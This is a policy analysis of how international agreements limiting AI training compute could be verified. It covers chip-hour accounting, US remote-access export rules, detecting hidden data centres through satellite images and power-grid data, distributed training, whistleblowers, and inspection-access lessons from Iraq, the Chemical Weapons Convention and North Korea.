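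When a model is trained on text it generates, generation can take up most of the chips' time. For a standard model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N operations and learning from it takes about 6N, so generation accounts for a quarter of the operations if the model learns from everything it writes. But chips are less efficient at generation because the model writes one token at a time. If they reach 5% of their top speed while generating and 40% while learning (assumed figures), generation takes up about 73% of the chip-hours. A meter that correctly identified this work as text generation would not detect that it was part of a training run.

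The two jobs can also take place far apart. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, using text that contributors around the world had generated on their own chips. The company used TOPLOC to check that the contributors had run the right model. In effect, they were serving the model to the company that was training it.

A verifier could still check how often the model changes. A company serving customers may use the same model for weeks, whereas reinforcement learning keeps sending updated versions to the chips that generate the text. If an operator committed to a cryptographic summary of the model on each group of chips, frequent changes would be a reason to ask questions. Slow outside connections would also limit updates, since a new trillion-parameter model would take more than 18 days to arrive over the 10-megabit connection. Operators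 would need supervised exceptions for genuine upgrades.

An agreement could also avoid the distinction by limiting the total computing that contributes to a model, including the computing used to generate text for its training. The verifier would then have to find out whether each batch of generated text went to a customer or back to the developer.

### Adding up the chip-hours

A verifier does not have to identify every calculation. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which an operator lists what its chips did, the verifier checks the list, and both work out whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a violation.

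A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier can confirm 95% of them, 360,000 remain unexplained, equal to 500 chips running all month. Over a year, the unexplained time adds up to about 4.4 million chip-hours. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million H100-hours to train, so this site would need seven years of unexplained time to match it, but twenty such sites together would need a little over four months. The verifier therefore has to add up the unexplained time across sites. An 18% error in reading the power meters would make that calculation almost useless.

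Krawec writes that the IAEA deals with imperfect evidence by comparing what a state reports, what inspectors collect and what appears in open sources. For computing, the staff who run the chips would be another source. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective, while Baker and colleagues say this is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

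| Evidence | What it can show | What it reveals to the verifier | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | How busy the chips are, and sometimes the rhythm of a training run | Very little | One busy server drew 18% less than its rating |
| Traffic volume | Whether separate groups of chips are exchanging large amounts of data | How the operator organises its cluster | Limits on traffic remain a proposal |
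| Traffic contents | Potentially, whether the cluster ran only the declared work | Parts of the model and data, unless a sealed device does the analysis | Still an open research problem |
| Committed logs and checkpoints | That the operator has not changed its account | Almost nothing until the verifier asks to see them | The cryptography is well established, but a log can be false from the start |
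| Re-running a sample | Whether the declared work really produced the declared result | The model, code and some data, inside a trusted cluster | Near-perfect detection of altered models when serving. Exact repeats of training only for small models |

### Renting chips in another country

None of this evidence shows who ordered the work. A data centre in Malaysia can buy its chips legally and rent them over the internet to a developer in China, who sends code and data and gets back answers or a finished model. The chips stay where they are, so neither counting them nor timing their replies would show anything wrong.

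For years this was lawful under US export rules, which controlled the movement of goods, software and technology. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this position to 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that the rules did not apply to providing computing power through the cloud. BIS repeated this advice in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent access to chips it was not allowed to buy.

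The US government had started to tighten this before November 2026. A January rule from BIS required licence applicants to list remote users who were based in China or seven other places, or who had parent companies there. The companies receiving the chips also had to screen out unauthorised remote users. In May, BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, even if the chips were going elsewhere. This covered Chinese companies that obtained the chips themselves, but left open whether customers who only rented them were covered.

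### The rule of 19 November 2026

A new rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says that the rule should prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, and that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes.

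The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Running all year, they would provide about 6.6 million chip-hours, roughly a fifth of what Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took to train.

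The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work as a unit. It also applies when a data centre's use changes, so one that starts out serving local firms may need a licence when it takes on a large Chinese customer. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's claims about the legality of these older arrangements are contestable.

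The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It describes these countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports.

The threshold is the easiest part of the rule to check, because an officer can calculate whether it is met from the number and type of chips. But it applies only to chips that serve certain customers, so the officer also has to find out who the customers are. That would take contracts, payment records and logs showing which customers used which chips. The data centre's operator keeps nearly all of these records. A front company can rent chips as easily as it can buy them, and renting doesn't require a warehouse or replicas.

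The rule also has an exemption based on purpose. Stan reports that it doesn't apply to the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. These systems have many harmless uses, but they increasingly rely on the same kind of model as chatbots, and both run on the same chips. To confirm that a Chinese customer was ranking videos, an officer would need workload evidence of the kind described above, much of which depends on unfinished technology. Until that technology is ready, officers would have to rely largely on the customer's own description of its work.

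## Could a hidden data centre stay hidden?

Power meters, network taps and re-run calculations work only at data centres that inspectors know about. To find the others, a verifier would probably start with aerial and satellite images, as Cold War intelligence agencies did. Such images have corrected some large errors and caused others.

### Bombers over Moscow, launchers in the desert

In July 1955 the Soviet air force flew its new long-range bomber, which NATO called the Bison, over an airfield near Moscow. Foreign attachés counted 28. According to the usual account, there were only 18, because ten bombers flew past, circled out of sight and came back with eight more. American analysts combined such sightings with guesses about factory output and forecast that the Soviets would have as many as 800 heavy bombers within about five years.

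The U-2, an American spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters, began crossing the Soviet Union in July 1956. The US Air Force believed there were already almost 100 Bison bombers, but photographs of nine long-range bomber bases showed none. Later flights covered more airfields, and the forecast fleet never appeared. Repeated coverage worked because heavy bombers need long runways, so analysts could check the likely bases one by one, and each empty base was evidence against a large fleet.

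Iraq's mobile missile launchers were much harder to count. During the 1991 Gulf War, aircrews reported destroying about 80 of them. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study commissioned by the US Air Force, later found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any. It concluded that most or all of the targets had been decoys, tanker trucks or other vehicles. Combining infrared and radar had not helped, because a tanker truck can look like a launcher in both. UN inspectors reportedly found some decoys convincing from 25 yards away.

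People on the ground could tell a decoy from a launcher by walking up to it. But inspectors who arrived after the war could not use this to work out how many launchers aircraft had destroyed, because a missing launcher might have been hidden rather than destroyed.

A treaty can make satellite monitoring more reliable. Under the INF Treaty, the United States could ask the Soviet Union up to six times a year to open the roofs of its SS-25 shelters and move the missiles outside, where satellites could photograph them. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined a database of 33 arms control treaties. They found ten clauses against interfering with satellites and similar surveillance, and seven bans on concealment, all in bilateral treaties. An AI treaty with many members would have no direct precedent for either type of provision.

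### What gives a large cluster away?

A data centre stays in one place for years, so satellites can photograph it repeatedly. Its cooling equipment is often the clearest sign of what it is. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building would look unusual in satellite images.

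The cooling equipment for a data centre with 1,000 H100s looks like what hospitals and supermarkets put on their roofs. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of software that searches satellite images for data centres. The software found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies have better images. But 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a warning from Epoch AI that many sites of under 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing power.

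| Sign | How a verifier might notice it | How a host might mask it |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Satellite images taken over months | Using an existing factory or tunnel |
| Power supply | New substations and lines, or utility records | Sharing an industrial site's supply, or generating power on site |
| Cooling equipment | Satellite or aerial photographs | Using a factory's towers, or water from a river |
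| Waste heat | Infrared images | Mixing it with a power station's warm water |
| Specialised equipment | Sales records for chips, transformers and chillers | Front companies, or domestic suppliers |

A host could also put the computers under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) found that powering and cooling 100,000 H100s there would be feasible, and that satellites would probably not detect the heat except in shallow, calm water. Repairs would be a severe problem because today's underwater capsules have to come to the surface for them, and Meta's 54-day training run for Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Construction would also be conspicuous, since perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites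 and disguised industrial buildings more likely.

### The power drawn by 100,000 chips

In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) gives a rating of about 14.3 kilowatts for Nvidia's air-cooled server with eight Blackwell B200 chips. He assumes that servers draw about 80% of their rating in practice, or 11.4 kilowatts here. A cluster of 100,000 B200s needs 12,500 of these servers, which together draw about 143 megawatts.

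Cooling adds to this. Parshall allows 60% extra for small improvised sites, which would bring the total to about 229 megawatts. A large purpose-built site should need less. Assuming 20% extra, it would draw about 172 megawatts, as much as 140,000 average American households. Network switches would add more. For 100,000 of the older H100s, Teague and colleagues estimate about 150 megawatts including switches, of which the chips use 70.

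Cooling the 172-megawatt site with water that warms by 10°C would take about four tonnes of water a second.

### Hiding behind a factory

A factory that already uses a lot of power can hide a cluster better than an empty building can. Parshall assumes the extra load would be noticeable unless the factory's average use was at least five times the cluster's. By this rule, 20,000 H100s drawing 32 megawatts would need a factory that averages about 160 megawatts. Roughly fifty industrial sites in the United States are large enough, including refineries, steel mills and chip factories.

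The 172-megawatt cluster would need a host averaging 860 megawatts, and only a few of the world's largest aluminium smelters and similar plants use that much. A state could instead cut a smelter's output and use the freed power for the chips. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so running the cluster for a year would reduce the smelter's output by about 108,000 tonnes. The state could publish false production figures, but foreign suppliers of raw material and buyers of the metal would have their own records.

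Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult. But they don't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 if the host actively tries to conceal them, and they note that researchers have barely studied such efforts.

### What splitting a training run costs

A developer could avoid needing a large building by dividing a training run among many small sites. In a newer training method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the sites average their changes, so they don't have to exchange corrections after every step. They can also compress the changes heavily before sending them. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so some of the work is wasted.

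Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated this for sites small enough to escape registration under the draft treaty, each with the computing power of up to 16 H100s. The sites had ordinary 100-megabit internet connections and up to two years to finish. Each site had to fit a copy of the model into its memory or share one with another site. This memory limit kept the model smaller than ideal for so much training, so the last column gives the size of a well-designed run in a single cluster that would produce an equally good model.

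| Operations in the split run | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent run in one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (the draft treaty's ban starts here) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1's largest model) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Splitting therefore wastes little compute for a run just above the treaty's limit but a lot for a large one. The larger figures are also the least certain, because the biggest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ operations and the simulator's efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model.

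Parshall adapted the same simulator, changing how it penalises large numbers of copies and giving each site a connection ten times faster. A run of 10²⁶ operations then needed 298 sites that obeyed the treaty's memory limit, about a sixteenth of Rahman's number, or 131 sites if the developer ignored the limit.

Capping internet speeds would do little to stop this. Rahman found that sites could exceed 10²⁵ operations while each used less than 40 megabits a second, well below the speed of the average American home connection. Ansari describes how a developer could do this without hidden buildings by renting from several cloud companies and keeping each order below the reporting threshold. Ansari also warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

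### Finding small sites on the power grid

Small sites still use a lot of electricity. Parshall estimates that a site with 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts including cooling, roughly as much as 20 American homes. Such a site also runs day and night, while most businesses use much less power after closing. Of 796 larger buildings with published meter readings, only six had a load nearly as steady.

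Canadian cannabis growers are a useful precedent. By the early 2010s, growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that they had about 4,000 sites at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts. The electricity company, BC Hydro, compared the power entering its local lines with customers' meter readings, much as inspectors do in a material balance, and cut the theft by more than 80%. A covert AI developer could avoid a mismatch by paying for its electricity, but its power use would then appear on a meter, and it would need to disguise that use as part of a larger customer's.

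### Published estimates of detection

Parshall calculated how many surprise visits inspectors would need to find at least one of these small sites. About 235,000 places in the United States use enough power to hide a 16-chip site. If a run of 10²⁶ operations is spread across 131 hidden sites, inspectors who choose places at random need about 2,650 visits a year for a 95% chance of finding one within two years. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 13 sites, which raises the number of visits to about 24,000 a year. The US workplace safety agency carries out around 30,000 inspections a year, so even that many visits is conceivable.

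Parshall chose 95% as a target, so it is not a prediction of how often covert projects would be caught. The calculation assumes that an inspector always recognises a hidden server room and that the developer doesn't generate its own power. If inspectors recognised only half of the server rooms they visited, they would need about twice as many visits. Most importantly, Parshall assumes that nobody has falsified the grid data. This is reasonable when a government is looking for a private company's project, but a state hiding its own project could alter the data before inspectors saw them.

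The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has considered cheating by a state in Plan A, its scenario of a verified agreement between the United States and China. *Introducing Plan A*, a summary of the scenario, reports the group's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. A reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a related estimate, that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate gives an 80% chance that the true figure lies in this range, assuming that China begins a year before the deal and that both governments act competently. According to the comment, the median estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s.

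This describes how much computing power China could divert, but not whether China could use it unnoticed. With B200 servers, which Parshall rates at about 18 H100s each, that much computing would draw about 1.1 gigawatts, including 20% for cooling. That is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, so China would have to spread the servers over many sites or hide an enormous power supply. The 98.5% estimate also depends on governments being able to trace chips from sales records to particular buildings, which Epoch AI managed for only 15% of chips. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and are still very uncertain.

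### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely independent ways of checking compliance. They think each could be enough on its own to verify an agreement if fully developed. They leave satellite images out of the six because they consider them less robust, and would use them only as a supplement.

| Layer | What it needs from the host |
|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | Secure chips that keep records and let the verifier analyse them |
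| Network taps | Permission to install devices between the chips |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Permission to install them, and a trusted cluster for repeating some of the work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Safe ways for staff to make contact. Some people will try without them |
| Interviews with staff | Access to the staff, preferably in private |
| National intelligence | Nothing, though the host can try to block it |

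The three technical layers have little chance of finding a hidden data centre directly, because nobody can attach a network tap to a cluster they don't know exists. They can help only if a register has tracked every chip into a monitored building, so that a missing chip stands out. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for monitoring known data centres, leaves out the case in which a government and its companies secretly build others. Its author calls this "a very important, upstream problem".

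That leaves the three layers that rely on people. According to Baker and colleagues, these also need the least preparation.

### Would anyone talk?

A covert project needs builders, electricians and technicians as well as researchers. If 200 people know about it and each has an independent 1% chance per year of telling a verifier, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 87%. With 20 people, it falls to 18%. Parshall estimates that one or two technicians could maintain all 131 small sites, although electricians, internet providers and the host companies' own staff might also notice something.

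The 1% figure may be far too high for a state project. About 150 people reportedly had access to the underground plant at Dimona, or some 3,000 person-years over the 20 years after it began making plutonium. Only one worker, Mordechai Vanunu, is known to have gone public. At that rate, a group of 200 would have about a 6% chance of producing a public whistleblower in a given year. One case is weak evidence, and private disclosures are probably more common. Israeli sources told the US embassy about the plant in 1967, and defectors revealed the scale of Biopreparat's work. Still, a secret can last for many years even when many people know it.

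Baker and colleagues propose programmes that enable and encourage staff to report violations confidentially. But a government can choose loyal staff, watch their communications and threaten their families, so a verifier might also have to offer informants a safe place to live.

Interviews give staff a chance to talk without having to approach inspectors themselves, and inspectors can compare their accounts for contradictions. Over about a month in early 2003, UN inspectors asked 38 Iraqis for private interviews, and only ten agreed to the inspectors' terms. Yet Iraq no longer had the weapons the inspectors were looking for. People may refuse an interview because they fear their government, even if it has nothing to hide.

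### When one host can defeat several layers

If six layers each have an independent 30% chance of revealing a covert project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. This is the main attraction of using many layers. But the calculation holds only if defeating one layer doesn't help the host state defeat the others, and a state can often defeat several at once. It can block network taps, sensors and most interviews by refusing entry, and weaken whistleblowing, interviews and the recruitment of spies by frightening its staff.

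Suppose there is a 50% chance that the host can disable all but one of the layers. The overall chance of detection is then about 59%, halfway between the 88% chance with every layer working and the 30% chance with only one. Adding a seventh layer that the same host could disable would raise this by only about two percentage points. A verifier would gain more by making the surviving layer harder to defeat. Raising that layer's chance of revealing the project from 30% to 60% when the others fail would raise the overall chance by 15 points.

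The verification layers that survive a host's obstruction are likely to depend on evidence outside its control. A foreign chipmaker keeps its sales records even if the host intimidates every technician, and a satellite can still photograph a new substation after the host has turned inspectors away. This protection is weaker against a state that makes its own chips.

Layers can also help one another, which the formula leaves out. A technician's vague tip might be useless as proof but narrow 235,000 possible hosts to the 50 factories in one industrial district. Inspectors could then visit all 50, or analysts could check years of satellite images for unexplained construction.

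## What happens when access is refused or an anomaly is found?

A tip or a satellite image can lead inspectors to the right site, but they still need access to it. In Iraq in 1991, inspectors watched evidence being driven away, and they recovered much of it because the UN Security Council backed them. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a strong right to demand inspections, but no member is known to have used that right.

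### Iraq's hidden magnets

The first nuclear inspectors to reach Iraq after the Gulf War, in May 1991, found wrecked buildings stripped of equipment. Iraq said that one site, Tarmiya, had made transformers, but its electricity supply was far too large for that. As soon as the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near another site. Thorne (1992) explains in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the discs were magnets from calutrons, machines that enrich uranium with magnetic fields.

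A second team followed the equipment to an army barracks at Abu Ghraib. Iraqi soldiers turned the inspectors away on 23 and 25 June, and when Iraq let them in, the equipment was gone. The American ambassador told the Security Council that Iraqi crews had been removing it while the inspectors waited. At one point the team had to step aside to let heavy lifting vehicles in.

On 28 June the inspectors arrived at another military camp without warning. While their colleagues argued at the gate, two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly 100 heavy vehicles loaded with equipment, some of it uncovered. Iraqi soldiers fired into the air to stop them.

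The UN Security Council responded the same day with its *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1991), which condemned Iraq and warned of "serious consequences". The Council sent the head of the IAEA and two senior UN officials to Baghdad that evening. Iraq first showed them objects that had not been in the convoy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Again Vows U.N. Access to Nuclear Sites*. On 7 July it gave in and declared three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported.

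Iraq had just lost a war and was under heavy sanctions, so it had reason to take the council's warning seriously. But later in the 1990s, a divided council grew "progressively more timid" towards Iraq, in the words of the Washington Institute, a US think tank.

### When is a refusal evidence?

The UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1991) shows how governments interpreted the refusals at Abu Ghraib. The Belgian ambassador spoke of a "presumption" that Iraq was hiding an ability to make bomb material. The French ambassador pointed out that the four-day delay had given Iraq time to remove traces. The Ecuadorian ambassador preferred not to guess at Iraq's motives.

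Belgium had the better argument because Iraq had agreed to let inspectors into any site, declared or not, and so had no lawful reason to refuse. The inspectors had also seen equipment at the barracks that was gone by the time they got in.

A refusal is weaker evidence of guilt when innocent hosts often refuse too. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a site is hiding something, and that guilty hosts refuse entry 90% of the time. If innocent hosts refuse 30% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of guilt to about 43%. If clear rules and penalties cut innocent refusals to 3%, a refusal raises the chance of guilt to about 88%. An AI agreement could therefore make refusals more informative by settling in advance which secrets a data centre may protect and how.

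Inspectors also can't tell from a refusal what the host is hiding. In July 1992 Iraq kept inspectors out of its agriculture ministry for about three weeks. The inspectors had reliable information that the ministry held weapons archives. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* notes that what they found inside was consistent with someone having removed items during the wait, and they could not recover anything that had been taken. In 2003 governments read too much into Iraq's poor cooperation and missing records, and went to war over weapons that no longer existed.

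### Challenge inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, tried to make access automatic. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. Wasil and colleagues note that the inspection can start within 12 hours of notification and that the accused state cannot refuse it.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) would carry out a challenge inspection, but only a member state can request one, according to FDD (2021), a Washington think tank. No state had done so when the Arms Control Association (2021) urged governments to set a precedent, and there is no public record of a request since. The OPCW says it keeps a 24-hour situation centre that could support a challenge inspection (OPCW, 2025).

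States have often suspected violations. In April 2018 a chemical attack killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, asks why the United States launched missile strikes when it could have requested an inspection. Ukraine accuses Russia of using chemical agents on the battlefield. The OPCW has made technical assistance visits to Ukraine, which it can do at Ukraine's invitation without entering Russia. FDD's *Syria Acts To Adhere to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) reports that Ukraine also wants a special investigative mechanism.

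A government that requests a challenge inspection has to accuse another state openly and may have to reveal how it learned of the site. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state will say it has been cleared, and it can demand an inspection of the accuser in return. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states tend not to use such inspections when a great power protects the suspect.

Short-notice inspections under the INF Treaty avoided most of these problems. Each side had a yearly quota of inspections and used it routinely, so a visit did not imply an accusation.

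### What managed access allows

States accepted challenge inspections partly because they could still protect unrelated secrets. Under managed access, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to whether a banned substance is present. It can also ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If the host restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way. For example, it might refuse to identify a commercial ingredient but let inspectors test it for nerve agents.

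Managed access also takes time. The host has up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country to let it into the site. Including the 12 hours' notice, up to five days can pass between notice and entry. While they wait, inspectors can check goods vehicles leaving the site, but not people or private cars.

These rules suit a chemical plant, where reactors and tanks are hard to remove and residues are hard to clean up. They would suit a data centre inspection only if the question were about hardware. For example, an inspector can check whether a hall holds more chips than its owner declared by counting servers with the screens off and the customers' names covered.

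Logging off the computers could destroy evidence of what the chips were computing. An AI agreement would therefore need to require the host, as soon as it received notice, to save the state of every running job and send the verifier a cryptographic summary of it before covering or disconnecting anything. The two sides could then argue about access without losing the evidence, provided the host had saved everything.

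### The empty tunnel at Kumchang-ri

In the late 1990s the United States suspected North Korea of building a secret reactor inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, satellites had photographed tunnels and pipelines there, and the military crew digging the tunnels had also built North Korea's main nuclear complex at Yongbyon. Analysts thought nearby dams might supply cooling water. FAS's *Kumchangni* says the excavation was large enough for a 200-megawatt reactor.

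A reactor would have broken the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and new power reactors. Angry members of the US Congress threatened to stop funding it. In *North Korea's Underground Construction* (1998), Quinones, a former State Department official, urged the government to inspect the site before drawing conclusions.

North Korea first said that the tunnels were for storing food and asked for $300 million to let Americans in. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*, it dropped this demand after months of negotiation, and the United States promised a potato-growing project. Washington also announced 400,000 tons of food aid the day before its inspectors arrived. It called the food purely humanitarian, but Manyin (2005), in *Foreign Assistance to North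 Korea*, describes it as payment for access. At the average value of American food aid to North Korea that year, 400,000 tons was worth about $128 million. (Some accounts give 600,000 tons, which was the total for the year.)

Fourteen Americans visited the site in May 1999 and spent three days measuring and filming every underground area. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), which reprints the State Department's report, says that most of the tunnels were bare rock and that there was no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. Government experts concluded that the tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a plutonium reactor, although major changes could make them usable. A second team found the complex unchanged and still empty in May 2000, according to the U.S. Department of State's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

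Satellite images had shown more vehicles at the site before the visit, and sceptics argued that North Korea might have removed equipment. But the tunnels were unfinished, and removing every trace of an installed reactor is much harder than driving away crated magnets.

In *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (2019), former CIA analyst Froscher calls the episode an embarrassment for US intelligence. Froscher thinks the Defense Intelligence Agency's belief that North Korea would cheat probably influenced how the agency saw the site. The big hole, unusual water supply and suspicious builder in the images were all real, but the images couldn't show what the hole was for.

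The general suspicion turned out to be right. North Korea was seeking enrichment technology from Pakistan at about the same time, and in 2002 US officials concluded that it had a secret uranium programme. *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites* (Albright and Faragasso, 2026) identifies a probable test site for nuclear weapon components one kilometre from the tunnels, visible in images from 2010 onwards. An inspection that clears one site does not rule out a secret programme elsewhere in the country.

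Even so, the visit was probably worthwhile. Without it, the United States might have abandoned a working freeze on plutonium production over an empty tunnel. But the visit also showed North Korea that it could charge for access, which is a good reason to settle the terms of access before a dispute begins.

### How much computing fits into a delay?

Chip investigations have moved slowly too. In the Super Micro case, ten months passed between the company's first pause in shipments and the US government's hold, and another four months passed before officials visited the customer's warehouse. US agents visited Megaspeed at least five months after the US government began investigating it.

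Such delays give a smuggler time to move chips. Under a treaty that limited training, they would also give a cheat time to finish training a model. The table shows what 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed could do in the time that several past delays lasted.

| Delay | Length | Operations by 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First refusal to entry at Abu Ghraib, 1991 | 3 days | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
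| Longest wait under the chemical weapons rules | 5 days | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Stand-off at Iraq's agriculture ministry, 1992 | 23 days | 7.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Government hold to warehouse visit, Super Micro case | About 4 months | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |

The draft treaty's ban starts at 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster could violate it within the shortest of these delays. Within the longest, it could train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A cluster ten times larger could do either in a tenth of the time.

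An agreement could require a suspect site to pause, or cut its power use to an agreed level, until inspectors get in. At $2.50 per chip-hour, pausing 10,000 chips would cost an honest operator about $600,000 a day. That is affordable for a few days if the agreement compensates operators who turn out to be innocent, but not for months. The pause would therefore need a deadline for the inspectors as well as the host.

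### Inspectors who depend on the company

Inspectors who get in on time may still rely on the company they are inspecting, or on a supplier that wants to keep its customers. Prosecutors say the Super Micro scheme used a "friendly" auditor, and Nvidia would be monitoring its own customers with its location software.

An inspectorate may also depend on the company for expertise. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate that can't hire such engineers would have to ask the company's own staff what its logs mean, and its best inspectors might hope to work for the company next. The OPCW also loses experience because it limits most staff to seven years. A verifier could pay more, borrow specialists from several governments and bar inspectors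 from joining companies they had recently inspected, though such restrictions would make recruitment harder.

### Inspections that start automatically

If states are reluctant to accuse each other, an agreement could let an anomaly in monitoring data trigger an inspection without any government having to request it. Such data could come from the global monitoring network that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose, which would collect electricity data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and voluntary reports from data centres.

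Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet side had to open the canister if the neutron reading was unexpected. For a data centre, the trigger for further inspection might be a power reading 20% above the declared level for three days.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues) scored 31 arms control agreements on the strength of their verification and concluded that deep access and automatic triggers matter most. The INF Treaty scored about 54 out of 100 and the Biological Weapons Convention about 19. The scores rate the treaties' design using weights the researchers chose, so they don't show that automatic triggers catch more cheating. The researchers also expect AI companies and governments to accept triggers more readily than deep access to models and data. Inspectors would then get many alarms but have limited means of finding out what caused them.

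A cheat could hide a violation by setting off more alarms than inspectors can investigate. Suppose inspectors can make ten visits a week, and a typical week brings ten false alarms. If a real violation sets off an eleventh alarm and inspectors choose ten of the eleven at random, they have a 91% chance of visiting the site of the violation. If the cheat also sets off 90 false alarms by briefly raising power use at other sites, that chance falls to about 10%.

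Flooding inspectors with alarms becomes expensive if each site has to pause until it explains its alarm. Pausing 90 sites with 10,000 chips each would cost about $54 million a day, and so many alarms in one country would justify sending more inspectors there. But a rival could exploit automatic pauses by tampering with a meter to shut down a competitor or get inspectors into its buildings. A pause should therefore require agreement between two independent measurements, such as the electricity company's meter and a sealed flow meter on the cooling pipes. Weaker alarms could lead to a written question first.

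Someone should also be able to stop an obviously abusive inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can block a challenge inspection within 12 hours, but only by a three-quarters majority. If the council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. An AI agreement could copy this rule, so that a suspect's allies would need to win a vote to block an inspection.

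Triggers would still miss a cheat who knew the threshold and stayed just below it, so inspectors would need to reserve some visits for sites that had set off no alarm.

### The European Commission's powers over AI providers

The European Union already has a version of this arrangement for AI models. Under the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can warn the European Commission about a general-purpose model that may pose serious risks, and officials decide what to do about each alert. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models. It can demand documents from providers and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

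Refusing access is itself a violation, as it was for Iraq. The European Commission can fine a provider that denies access or gives misleading information up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

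These powers let the Commission examine models whose providers it can identify, but they don't give it a general right to enter data centres and count chips. A fine linked to turnover would also do little to deter a foreign government running a secret project.
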